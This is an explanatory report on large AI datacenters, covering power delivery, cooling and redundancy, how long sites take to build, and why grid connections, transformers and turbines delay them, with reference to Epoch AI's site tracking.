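# Build Times and Power Limits of AI Datacenters, and What They Mean for Resilience

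## What is a large AI datacenter, and what does it need to run?

A datacenter is a building, or group of buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. In an AI datacenter, most computing happens on specialized chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) and custom designs such as Google's TPUs. AI companies use these sites to develop models and run them for customers. The biggest site can now supply more than 1,000 megawatts (MW) to its computing equipment, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Such a site takes years to build, and its electricity supply can take longer, so AI capacity is slow to expand and slow to replace if destroyed.

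Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks AI datacenters through satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts several buildings as one datacenter if they are within roughly 10 km of each other, share a hardware owner or operator, and run AI hardware. A "datacenter" in its figures is therefore often a campus that the operator opens one building at a time.

### From the power station to the chip

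Power stations feed the transmission grid at high voltage because this reduces the current needed to carry the same power, and so reduces the energy lost as heat along the line. The datacenter's processors run at 0.8 to 1.2 volts, according to *EasyRider* (2026), an engineering paper on power swings during AI training. The equipment in between lowers the voltage in steps, isolates faults and supplies power during interruptions. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research center, describes a generic version of this chain of equipment.

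The line ends at a substation next to the datacenter, where large power transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use, typically between 12 and 35 kilovolts. If the line or the substation fails, everything that depends on it loses grid power at the same time. From the substation, power flows to the switchgear, an assembly of circuit breakers and conductors that divides the power among separate feeders and disconnects a faulty one. A fault on one feeder cuts grid power only to the blocks it serves.

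Each feeder supplies what Challa and colleagues call a power pod, a repeatable block that serves 2.5 MW of computing equipment in their worked example. A pod has its own smaller transformer, a switchboard, a standby generator, a transfer switch, distribution units that feed the racks, and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which consists of batteries and their electronics. When grid power fails, the batteries take over immediately. If the interruption lasts, the generator starts and the transfer switch connects the pod to it. The generator can also power the pod if its transformer fails. If the UPS has failed, the servers have no power until the generator is running, so they go down. A failed distribution unit affects only the racks it feeds, and those with a second cord from an independent path keep running.

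Challa and colleagues calculate that 100 MW of computing equipment needs 40 pods, with 40 generators and 160 UPS modules, and that 500 MW needs 200 generators and 800 UPS modules. A working cluster of about 100 MW is divided into units of similar size. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) gives a planning budget of 2.7 MW of computing equipment for each main switchboard, so one switchboard accounts for less than 3% of the cluster. Faults low in the power chain are frequent but affect little equipment, and the effect grows the higher up a fault occurs.

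Some operators now put batteries in each rack instead of using a central UPS, which could save about 10% of the energy consumed in the power chain, according to *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026).

Standby generators, most of which burn diesel, can cover an outage of hours but can't replace a grid connection that stays down for weeks. Operators often size them to carry the whole site at its peak, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that backup capacity is sometimes far below that, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Pollution rules also limit their use. In the United States, a facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements, and gigawatt-scale diesel generation could reach that threshold within a few hours, as Epoch AI points out in *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

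The grid must also have enough generation. Planners judge this by firm capacity, the generating capacity they can count on when power is needed most, rather than by each plant's maximum output. A gas plant with a secure fuel supply contributes close to its full rating, while a solar farm contributes almost nothing on a winter evening. Datacenters run around the clock, so they depend on firm capacity regardless of what power their owners contract to buy. Microsoft, for example, plans a 250 MW solar project alongside its Mount Pleasant datacenter, but Epoch AI explains that the solar output will offset the site's gas power, not run the site.

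### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Nvidia's NVL72, a standard AI rack, holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall with a footprint of about half a square meter, and its processors use more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in ordinary datacenters commonly use 10 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove heat at the NVL72's density, so operators pump a liquid coolant through metal plates mounted on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a water loop, which carries it out of the room.

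Datacenters commonly release the heat outside in one of two ways. Chillers with evaporative towers cool well but lose some of the water to evaporation. Air-cooled chillers, which blow outside air over refrigerant coils, reuse far more of the water but need more electricity. If the cooling fails, the chips overheat, and operators have to slow them or shut them down even though the power is still on. A datacenter therefore needs backup for its pumps and chillers as well as its servers.

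A site's size depends on which power figure is used. IT power is the electricity drawn by the servers and network equipment. Facility power adds cooling, conversion losses and all other uses on the site. The ratio of facility power to IT power at full load is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), which Epoch AI assumes is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. By Epoch AI's factors, each watt of chip power requires about 1.74 watts of IT power once the rest of the server and the network are included, or about 2.4 watts of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. GPUs therefore account for only about 40% of a site's power, which matches the share reported in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. When a company announces "one gigawatt" without saying whether it means IT or facility power, the number of chips can differ by a fifth or more.

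### Redundancy and availability

Redundancy is spare equipment or supply that takes over when a part fails. Engineers write N for the number of units a site needs, N+1 for that number plus one spare, and 2N for a complete second set. Availability is the share of time a facility works. A year has 8,760 hours, so the expected downtime is 8,760 hours multiplied by one minus the availability:

| Availability | Common name | Downtime per year |
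|---|---|---|
| 99% | two nines | about 88 hours |
| 99.9% | three nines | about 9 hours |
| 99.99% | four nines | about 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | five nines | about 5 minutes |

A single spare can greatly reduce the time a datacenter spends short of full power. In Argonne's 100 MW design, three sets of transformers carry the load and a fourth stands by. Suppose, for illustration, that each set works 99% of the time and that they fail independently. Without the spare, all three must work at once, which happens 97% of the time (0.99 cubed), so the site falls short of full power for about 260 hours a year. With the spare, any three of the four are enough, and the shortfall drops to about five hours a year.

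Both assumptions can fail. A flood or a fault on the shared grid connection may disable all four sets at once, so the spare doesn't help. And an N+1 site has no spare while it waits for a failed transformer to be replaced, which can take a long time. Parts in series also reduce reliability. A chain of five links that each work 99.9% of the time works 99.5% of the time, which means about 44 hours of downtime a year. Challa and colleagues therefore want engineers to assess redundancy over the whole path from grid to rack, rather than infer it from one duplicated component.

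Availability is also an average, so 88 hours of downtime could be many brief interruptions or one outage of nearly four days. And a figure based on ordinary years is a poor guide to an event that destroys equipment.

### Why companies put so many chips in one place

These chips are used for training and inference. A training run is the computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier training run takes around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and a single chatbot response around 10<sup>14</sup>, so one run takes roughly as many calculations as a trillion responses.

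Training is the reason datacenters place chips close together. Each chip works on part of a shared calculation, and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin, so one slow link delays all of them. Short cables and dense racks keep the exchange fast. Using one site also means fewer network links that can fail and a single set of permits.

Companies could spread inference over many sites, wherever they find power, because each request uses only a small part of the hardware and distance to the user adds little delay. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes roughly ten seconds to write a thousand words.

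Whether training will stay on single sites is less certain. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected most training to stay on single sites for two more years, because datacenters were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs, but called this a best guess. Power supply will eventually limit how large a run one site can hold. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts (GW), and Ostrovsky notes that on current trends a frontier training run could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. Companies could then link several sites by fiber-optic cable. An Epoch AI study has outlined a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites.

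Most large sites do a mix of work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and development. In 2024, final training runs used less than half of its research and development compute, and experiments used the rest. Losing a site would therefore seldom mean losing only one training run.

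### Present scale and cost

In late November 2026, the largest known AI datacenter was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimated that it had 1,246 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, the GPU usually used for such comparisons. The ranking can change quickly. Only weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind an Amazon site that Anthropic uses. The figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

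The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity has grown faster, with the record doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. The largest site under construction, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,260 MW in 2028.

Epoch AI estimated that AI datacenters worldwide needed about 30 GW of facility power capacity at the end of 2025 to run every chip at full power, close to the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the rated power of all AI chips sold by the major manufacturers by 2.5 to account for everything else in the facility. Actual consumption is lower, typically 60 to 80% of capacity at the sites Epoch AI tracks.

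Epoch AI's database of individual sites allows a rough, newer estimate of the world total. Its 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, and Epoch AI estimates that they held 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). If their share of power is similar, the world total is now around 44 GW of facility power. It may well be higher, because the database favors recent sites with efficient chips.

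In Epoch AI's current model, the capital cost is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for hardware. Hardware is about two thirds of the total in both. At the newer rate, a site the size of Colossus 2 costs about $47 billion.

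Electricity is a small part of the cost of a large AI datacenter. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, with capital costs spread over the useful life of the assets. The model's inputs (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% utilization) imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion, or 7% of the total. Servers left idle for lack of power cost their owner far more than the power would have, which is why companies will pay a great deal to get power sooner.

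### Few owners, and parts that arrive at different speeds

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from other companies. Datacenters are also concentrated geographically, with 37 of the 99 tracked sites in five US states.

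AI compute is also concentrated by site, but less so. The five largest sites have 28% of the IT power in Epoch AI's database. After adjusting for the database's coverage, I estimate that they have perhaps an eighth of the world's AI compute, and that Colossus 2 alone has about 4%. These shares are rough because they use power as a proxy for compute and because the coverage estimate has a wide margin of error. No single site comes near to holding most of the world's capacity, though one site may hold a large part of a particular company's capacity.

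The parts of a datacenter also have very different lead times, meaning the time from ordering a part, or deciding to build it, until it works. For chips, Epoch AI assumes about three months between sale and operation. *From Grid to Chip*, a review from Aalborg University (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), reports that buildings typically take 18 to 36 months and work on the grid takes 5 to 10 years. Large transformers, switchgear and standby generators are slow to arrive, and average lead times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. The whole site has to wait for its slowest part, however small that part's share of the cost. The review describes finished datacenters that cannot connect to the grid.

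## How long does a large AI datacenter take to build?

The first building of a large AI datacenter usually starts running 16 to 33 months after builders clear the land, and a campus typically needs two years or more to reach a gigawatt. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has been about twice as fast, using shortcuts that other companies can only partly copy. These figures exclude the site search and the early permits and orders, which can add more than a year.

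### From land to running servers

A developer first looks for land with access to a lot of power. In the United States, this favors the Midwest and the South, which have more natural gas and less red tape, according to Epoch AI. The search usually happens out of public view. Amazon cleared land for a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, in February 2024, but it had chosen the site in late 2022, according to *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject*, an article on the jobs site WhatJobs.

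The developer then needs building, water and air-quality permits. Even a site that runs on grid power normally needs an air permit for its backup generators. Approval times vary widely. Texas approved a 360 MW gas plant for OpenAI's campus in Abilene six days after Crusoe, the company building the campus, applied. In New Jersey, a developer that wants to power a Microsoft datacenter with ship engines has repeatedly failed to get its air permit, and the stricter permit it may need instead would take years. Both cases come from *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an analysis by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and datacenter projects.

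Developers can design the datacenter and order equipment while they wait for permits. Ordering the electrical equipment with long delivery times before every approval arrives saves months, but the developer may end up with equipment for a site it can't build. Repeating a design also saves time. Abilene has eight buildings, each with 103 MW of IT power, so Crusoe could start later buildings while it was still finishing the first.

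Builders then put up the shell, which consists of the foundations, steel frame, walls and roof. This takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, according to Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026), but the largest AI projects often go faster. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* reports that builders at a second OpenAI campus in Texas cleared land in August 2025, had just begun the first steel frame in mid-January 2026 and were putting on the roof by mid-April.

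Crews can build the substation and install chillers and generators outside while others work on the interior. The servers go in later because they need a dry room, power and cooling before they can run. Testing comes last because engineers have to check the power, cooling and network together under load. Testing doesn't catch every problem. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that the Abilene site went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

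The opening date depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps in which each step has to wait for the one before it. Speeding up any other step doesn't bring that date forward. The first building in Abilene is an example. The dates below come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and from Cleanview.

| Date | Building 1 | Power supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | | A 200 MW substation opens and later expands |
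| May 2024 | Land clearing begins | |
| September 2024 | The building starts to rise | |
| December 2024 | | Crusoe orders ten gas turbines |
| June 2025 | Chillers are in place and the first server racks arrive | |
| September 2025 | The building is running | Five turbines are in place, five are unfinished, and so is a new 1 GW substation |
| March 2026 | | The gas plant looks complete |

Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation sufficient for the first two buildings. Building 1's opening date therefore depended on the land, shell, cooling and servers, which took 16 months, and faster turbine delivery would not have opened it sooner. Without that substation, the building might have stood idle for perhaps six months until the gas plant was ready. The later buildings needed new power, so the turbines and the larger substation could determine when they opened.

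### How Epoch AI measures build times

Epoch AI spots land clearing and new roofs on free satellite images, which arrive about every three days. It also buys sharper images, which show the cooling units and generators. Permits help it work out what a company plans to build next.

Epoch AI uses three milestones:

- **Start of construction:** the first visible land clearing or building work.
- **First operation:** the first sign that the site is drawing power for its computers. Without direct evidence, Epoch AI assumes that this happens 150 days after the roof is complete, which allows time for the interior, the racks and the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, it moves the date back.
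- **One gigawatt:** the first date on which facility power reaches 1 GW, even if the campus is still growing.

The 150-day default for the gap between a finished roof and operation looks short, since the gap is often six to nine months in Epoch AI's own site records. The fourth building in Abilene had a complete roof by late September 2025 and probably began running in May 2026. Epoch AI assumes a six-month gap in its *Google Omaha* entry.

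Observers can also mistake a finished-looking building for an operating one. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (Stewart and Cottier, 2026) estimated that Abilene had four operating buildings and 0.6 GW of working capacity. Stewart and Cottier (2026) later cut the capacity figure to 0.3 GW. A 50 MW building in New Jersey had all its rooftop cooling and a reported start date of October 2025, but SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* found from drone images that it was still not operating in March 2026.

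The power estimates add further error. Actual cooling capacity can be as little as half or as much as twice what Epoch AI's model gives, although the model has come within about 25% in the cases Epoch AI could check. Clouds hide sites from satellites, and counties publish different kinds of permit. Epoch AI also inferred some dates from others. For example, it assumed that five New Carlisle buildings were running based on how long earlier ones had taken. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes the work harder to repeat.

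The choice of starting point can matter more than all of this. *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (DataCenterNews, 2025) reports that Amazon dates construction at New Carlisle from September 2024 and says seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI counts 16 months for the same buildings, from land clearing in February 2024 to June 2025.

### Planned and actual dates

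In November 2025, Epoch AI reported forecasts of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. No site it tracked had yet reached a gigawatt, and the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) repeated the range in January as just over a year to about 3.6 years.

A year later, several of those forecasts can be compared with what happened. The gigawatt dates below are approximate. They are based on facility power, estimated by multiplying Epoch AI's figures for IT power by its standard peak PUE. For Abilene, they use Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building.

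| Site | Land clearing | First operation | 1 GW of facility power | Forecast for 1 GW, made in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | June 2026 (1.3 years) | February 2026 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 (16 months) | March 2026 (2.1 years) | January 2026 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 (16 months) | November 2026 (2.4 years) | July 2026 |
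| Microsoft, Atlanta area | April 2023 | October 2025 (30 months) | Not reached; about 0.8 GW at full size | March 2026, borderline |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 (33 months) | Not reached after 3.4 years | None given |
| Google Omaha | November 2021 | April 2024 (28 months) | Not planned | None given |

The three AI datacenter sites that have reached a gigawatt took between 1.3 and 2.4 years to do so. Most of the dates behind these figures come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. The range makes building look faster than it is, because slower projects aren't counted until they reach a gigawatt. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus had only 369 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's record, so it will probably raise the upper end of the range above 3.6 years.

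All three were two to four months later than forecasts made less than a year ahead. Epoch AI had also expected Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio to pass a gigawatt in May 2026, but by November the campus was not among the five largest sites by IT power, so its IT power was below 473 MW. Part of that gap may reflect a new estimate rather than slow construction. Companies' earlier goals were further off. Meta once aimed to bring a gigawatt online in 2025, according to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*.

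Abilene shows that a fast start doesn't guarantee a fast finish. Its first two buildings took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, the fastest build Cleanview had measured. The third and fourth were due to finish in March 2026, according to building permits. Epoch AI estimates that they began running in late May, but Cleanview, citing Crusoe, reported that they were still offline in June. New Carlisle, which relied on the grid, started a few months before Abilene and reached a gigawatt about eight months earlier.

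Microsoft announced its Wisconsin datacenter campus in May 2024, ten months after land clearing began. It completed the first facility in June 2026 and said this was ahead of schedule (Microsoft, 2026). Work on the second phase paused in January 2025. Epoch AI previously expected the full campus to be running by September 2027, but now expects this in the second quarter of 2028.

Size explains little of the difference in time to first operation. Google's first building in Omaha had 79 MW of IT power and took 28 months, while Colossus 2 opened with 239 MW after 8 months.

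### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

xAI built its first Memphis datacenter, Colossus, in 122 days in 2024. The company has said that others told it to expect 24 months, a remark that the investment firm BOND quotes in a presentation. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis were equally impressed: Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, described a cluster "erected from scratch in 122 days".

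xAI built its Memphis datacenter in 122 days inside a shuttered Electrolux factory, as Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* explains, so it had no land to clear and no shell to build. The 122 days also count only from the start of work on the site, which leaves out the search for the building. The fair comparison is therefore with the time other companies need after the roof is on. Epoch AI's default for that stage is 150 days, and many buildings take six to nine months. xAI was faster than that by about five months at most, far less than the 20 months its own comparison suggests.

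Temporary power also saved time. A company that waited for a permanent grid connection could not have matched the 122 days. Mobile generators arrived in June 2024, and xAI switched on the first cluster in September, according to a timeline from Cleanview. In May 2025 an environmental group published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at the site, which now also has a 300 MW grid supply.

Colossus was also much smaller when it opened than it is today. It started with the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100s and did not double that until February 2025. By June 2026 it had the equivalent of 276,000, with 340 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. News reports often pair the 122 days with a figure of 300 MW, which is too high for the site at opening.

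xAI used much the same approach for Colossus 2. It started with an existing building, added batteries, and put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. This worked well, but not as well as the company claimed. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster, a claim that 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* set against satellite evidence. Epoch AI estimates that it had 239 MW of IT power that month and passed a gigawatt of facility power by mid-June.

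Colossus is still useful evidence of how quickly a company could replace lost capacity. A company that already has a suitable building, chips and temporary power can start running a large cluster in about four months. The supply of such buildings and generators limits how many companies could do this at once.

### Why the record keeps doubling

IT power at the record site doubles about every ten months and computing capacity about every seven, which implies that computing capacity per watt grows by roughly 40% a year. Both trends rest on a short history. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI starts the compute trend with the launch of Colossus in 2024 and considers its data likely to cover the true leaders only from 2024 to 2028.

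A record that doubles every ten months may seem to conflict with projects that take two years or more. It doesn't, because companies build many sites at once and make each new one larger. Suppose that every site takes *T* months to build and the record doubles every *d* months. Over the time it takes to build one site, the record grows by a factor of

2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup>.

If the size of the largest datacenter doubles every ten months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>2.4</sup>, or about 5.3, during a two-year build. A company that wants the record in two years must start a site about five times as large as today's record holder. If the build takes 3.6 years, the site must be about 20 times as large. Long build times don't slow this trend as long as companies can finance and power such large projects, but they could if larger sites also took longer to build.

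Campuses also open in stages, so a site can set the record for computing capacity more than once before it is complete. In Epoch AI's data, New Carlisle set the record in June 2025 with seven buildings. Microsoft's Atlanta site passed it in October, and New Carlisle regained the lead in December with eleven buildings.

The trend is weak evidence of how quickly companies could respond to a surprise. Sites that set records in 2026 broke ground in 2024 or early 2025, and most of the sites that will set records through early 2028 are already under construction. If a company decides today to build much more, most of the added capacity will arrive in 2028 or later, unless the company finds a shortcut like xAI's.

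### Labor, local opposition and disputed delays

Large sites need thousands of workers for a short time. More than 6,000 people a day worked at Abilene in September 2025, according to Cheddar's *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas*, and crews worked around the clock. Microsoft employed nearly 10,000 construction workers over two years in Wisconsin to build a facility that now has about 550 full-time staff.

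There is little direct evidence that a shortage of workers delayed any of the sites above, but demand for workers is high. Abilene belongs to Stargate, a $500 billion program by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank with seven US sites. If the six largest each needed 6,000 workers at once, the program would need 36,000. Two of those campuses are 20 km apart, and Microsoft is taking over a 900 MW expansion next to Abilene, so these projects probably compete for the same electricians and pipefitters.

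Local opposition can stop a project. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a site, has banned future datacenters, and residents have opposed the Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan. The effect on these two Stargate projects is less clear. The Lordstown site is mainly a factory for servers and datacenter equipment, with a small datacenter planned, and builders were already laying foundations at the Michigan campus in March 2026. Opponents may have more success blocking a datacenter's power supply than its construction. In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to a 2.45 GW Stargate campus, and environmental groups have asked federal regulators for more time for public comment. Cleanview warns that this could delay the project by years.

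Opposition can also cause delays that don't appear in build-time data. Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, so if a town turns a developer away and the developer loses a year finding another site, the average doesn't include that year.

The same choice of sample explains much of the disagreement over how widespread delays are. The most pessimistic estimates are for announced projects. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025–2027* counted nearly 600 US projects, totaling over 30 GW, with announced opening dates in 2026, and predicted that about 200 of them, totaling 10 GW, would open that year. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and that only half of those will reach their planned power. It concludes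 that companies will use 25% of the planned power, which is probably too low because it doesn't count the power used by sites that open below their planned size.

Epoch AI is more optimistic about sites where work has begun. It says the largest datacenters go from empty land to operation in under two years, and Stewart and Cottier judged in April 2026 that the Stargate sites still had enough time to finish by 2029. That view fits New Carlisle and Abilene, where delays lasted months, but it fits Microsoft's two sites less well, because each took at least two and a half years to open its first building.

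Even the start of construction is weak evidence of progress if little work follows. Fermi, the developer of what was then the world's largest planned datacenter, said in early 2026 that it had paused work because it had finished the first phase so quickly. Satellite images suggested that no significant construction had followed, according to Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble*.

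Many projects also wait for electricity. Lovely, citing the property firm JLL, puts the average US wait for power at four years, which is longer than any site in the comparison above took to open its first building.

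## Why does a grid connection often take longer than the building?

A developer can start building once it has land and permits, but it can't draw power from the grid until a utility has studied its request, strengthened the surrounding network and obtained equipment that takes several years to arrive. Time to power is the industry's term for the wait from the developer's first request until the utility can deliver the contracted electricity. The US average is four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022, according to Lovely. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest datacenter market, a 100 MW connection takes seven years on average.

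These averages overstate how long finished buildings stand idle, because developers often request power before they start to build, and they look for sites where the grid has spare capacity. New Carlisle relied on the grid and reached a gigawatt 2.1 years after land clearing. But if a developer requests power on the day construction starts, and the building takes 30 months and the connection 48, the building will stand idle for 18 months unless the developer finds another source of power.

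### Too few plants, too few lines, too little equipment

A "power shortage" can mean that a region has too few power plants, that its lines can't carry enough electricity to the site, or that a utility can't get the equipment it needs. Each problem has a different remedy, and solving one may not help a site that also faces another.

PJM, the largest US grid operator, is short of power plants. It serves an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, where plant owners retired about 54 GW of capacity between 2011 and 2023, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026). New gas plants made up for the retirements while demand was flat, but the region had used up its surplus by the time datacenter demand surged in 2024. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM's 2025 forecast has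 peak demand growing by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from datacenters.

Northern Virginia also has too few transmission lines. PJM calculates how much capacity each zone needs and how much it could import in an emergency. The zone that includes Northern Virginia needs 27,507 MW for 2027/28, up 1,847 MW in a year. Its import limit fell by 933 MW to 6,441 MW, largely because of new demand in the area. PJM's *2027/2028 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2025) concludes that the zone cannot import enough to meet its needs in some emergencies. A new power plant in Ohio would not help if the lines into Virginia were already full.

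Equipment shortages can delay a project even where there are enough power plants and lines. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by SemiAnalysis, gives the example of a utility that promises a datacenter 500 MW in 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers or high-voltage circuit breakers sooner. The analysis adds that utilities often pay no penalty for missing the date.

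Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity and that the problem is connecting new datacenters and power plants to the grid. PJM, however, argues that its connection process is no longer the main obstacle. About 57 GW of power projects have finished PJM's studies and have a connection agreement or an offer of one, but many have stalled over local permits, equipment or other problems outside its control.

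PJM has an interest in defending its process, but the cancellations support its case. Since 2020, developers have cancelled about 24 GW of projects that already had signed connection agreements. The two views can also be reconciled, because most plants that could open by June 2027 applied between 2015 and 2021, under PJM's older, slower process. Slow connections in those years are therefore one reason the region now has too few plants.

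### From the first request to the first power

The process starts when the developer submits a request stating where the site is, how much power it needs and when. The request may go to the local utility, the regional grid operator or both. In California, for example, the local utilities study the requests.

Engineers then carry out a load study, in which they add the datacenter to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand to see whether any line or transformer would be overloaded. They also check what happens when equipment fails. Suppose two lines supply an area with a peak demand of 450 MW, and each line can carry 600 MW. The area has to keep its power if one line fails, so it can safely use only 600 MW of the combined 1,200 MW. A 300 MW datacenter would raise the peak to 750 MW, so the utility would have to add or strengthen a line, even though the existing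 lines would carry less than two thirds of their combined capacity when both are working.

The study lists the upgrades needed and estimates their cost. The developer can then withdraw or continue to a more detailed study of the physical connection, which produces a second estimate. If the developer accepts the second estimate, it signs an agreement. Utilities increasingly also ask for a large deposit, a letter of credit or a commitment to pay for power whether or not the site uses it, so that other customers don't end up paying for a line that nobody needs.

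The utility usually waits until then to order the equipment and begin construction. It may need new transformers and breakers, a substation, a longer line and permits for the route. The last step is energization, when the utility connects the site and starts to deliver power, often in stages as more buildings open.

Most of the good data on how long these steps take is for power plants, which go through a separate but similar process. The median plant that signed a connection agreement in 2023 had waited 34 months since its first request, according to Works in Progress. That figure doesn't include the time it takes to build the upgrades.

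### How speculative requests slow everyone down

Requesting a connection has been cheap, but getting one takes years. A developer that might want 500 MW in four years therefore has good reason to apply now, perhaps in several places, and decide later. When many developers do this, the wait gets longer for everyone.

In April 2026, the main grid operator in Texas, ERCOT, had about 410 GW of requests from large customers in its connection queue, by Lovely's figures. That is nearly five times ERCOT's record demand of 85.9 GW, set in August 2024, and about nine times what all the world's AI datacenters now need. Developers can't intend to build more than a fraction of what they have requested.

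Speculative requests use up engineers' time, but they do more harm when developers withdraw them. In each study, engineers assume that earlier applicants will go ahead and that the utility will build the upgrades those applicants need. Suppose datacenter A needs a new line and datacenter B, next in the queue, can use the spare capacity on it. If A withdraws, engineers have to remove the line from the model and study B again, and B may have to pay for the whole line. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind project's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project was already operating. Higher and less predictable costs lead more developers to hedge with extra requests, which makes the queue longer.

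Grid operators have responded by raising deposits and requiring proof that the developer has land. Many also study projects in groups, so one withdrawal changes the results less. Works in Progress proposes that they also auction places in a faster queue. A developer knows better than the grid operator how likely its project is to succeed, and would bid little for a place if it didn't expect to build.

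### Transformers and turbines

Large power transformers and gas turbines now take about twice as long to arrive as before. PJM reports that lead times for turbines, and for the transformers that raise a power plant's output to grid voltage, have grown from 18 months to between three and four years. Lovely gives a lead time of two to four years for large power transformers from most manufacturers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also give three to four years, but several of their other figures match PJM's, so this estimate is probably not independent.

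PJM's figures deserve more weight than a commercial analyst's because PJM submitted the underlying analysis to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the regulator of interstate electricity, and opponents can challenge it there. The figures are also consistent with the doubling of transformer lead times reported in the Aalborg University review.

These delays can affect both a datacenter's own connection, which may need a large transformer, and the power plants that would supply it, which need them too. PJM estimates that developing a gas plant now takes 44 months, up from 24. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate four years or more, and up to six for the most efficient plants, which use the turbine's exhaust heat to generate more electricity. They expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027, because satellite images show too few plants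 in advanced construction for more than that.

Manufacturers are cautious about expanding despite high prices and demand, probably because that demand may not last. US electricity use was almost flat between 2005 and 2023, which gave them little reason to keep spare capacity. A new factory also has to sell equipment for many years to pay for itself, and today's orders are a poor guide to demand in the 2030s. Of the 24 GW of projects that PJM developers cancelled after signing connection agreements, 13.5 GW were gas plants. SemiAnalysis has warned that turbine orders may have reached a temporary peak and reports that many more turbines have become available for resale. If that continues, buyers may wait less than the quoted lead times, and manufacturers that expanded late may have idle factories.

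### How much room does the grid have left?

Headroom is the firm capacity a grid has left for new customers:

headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves.

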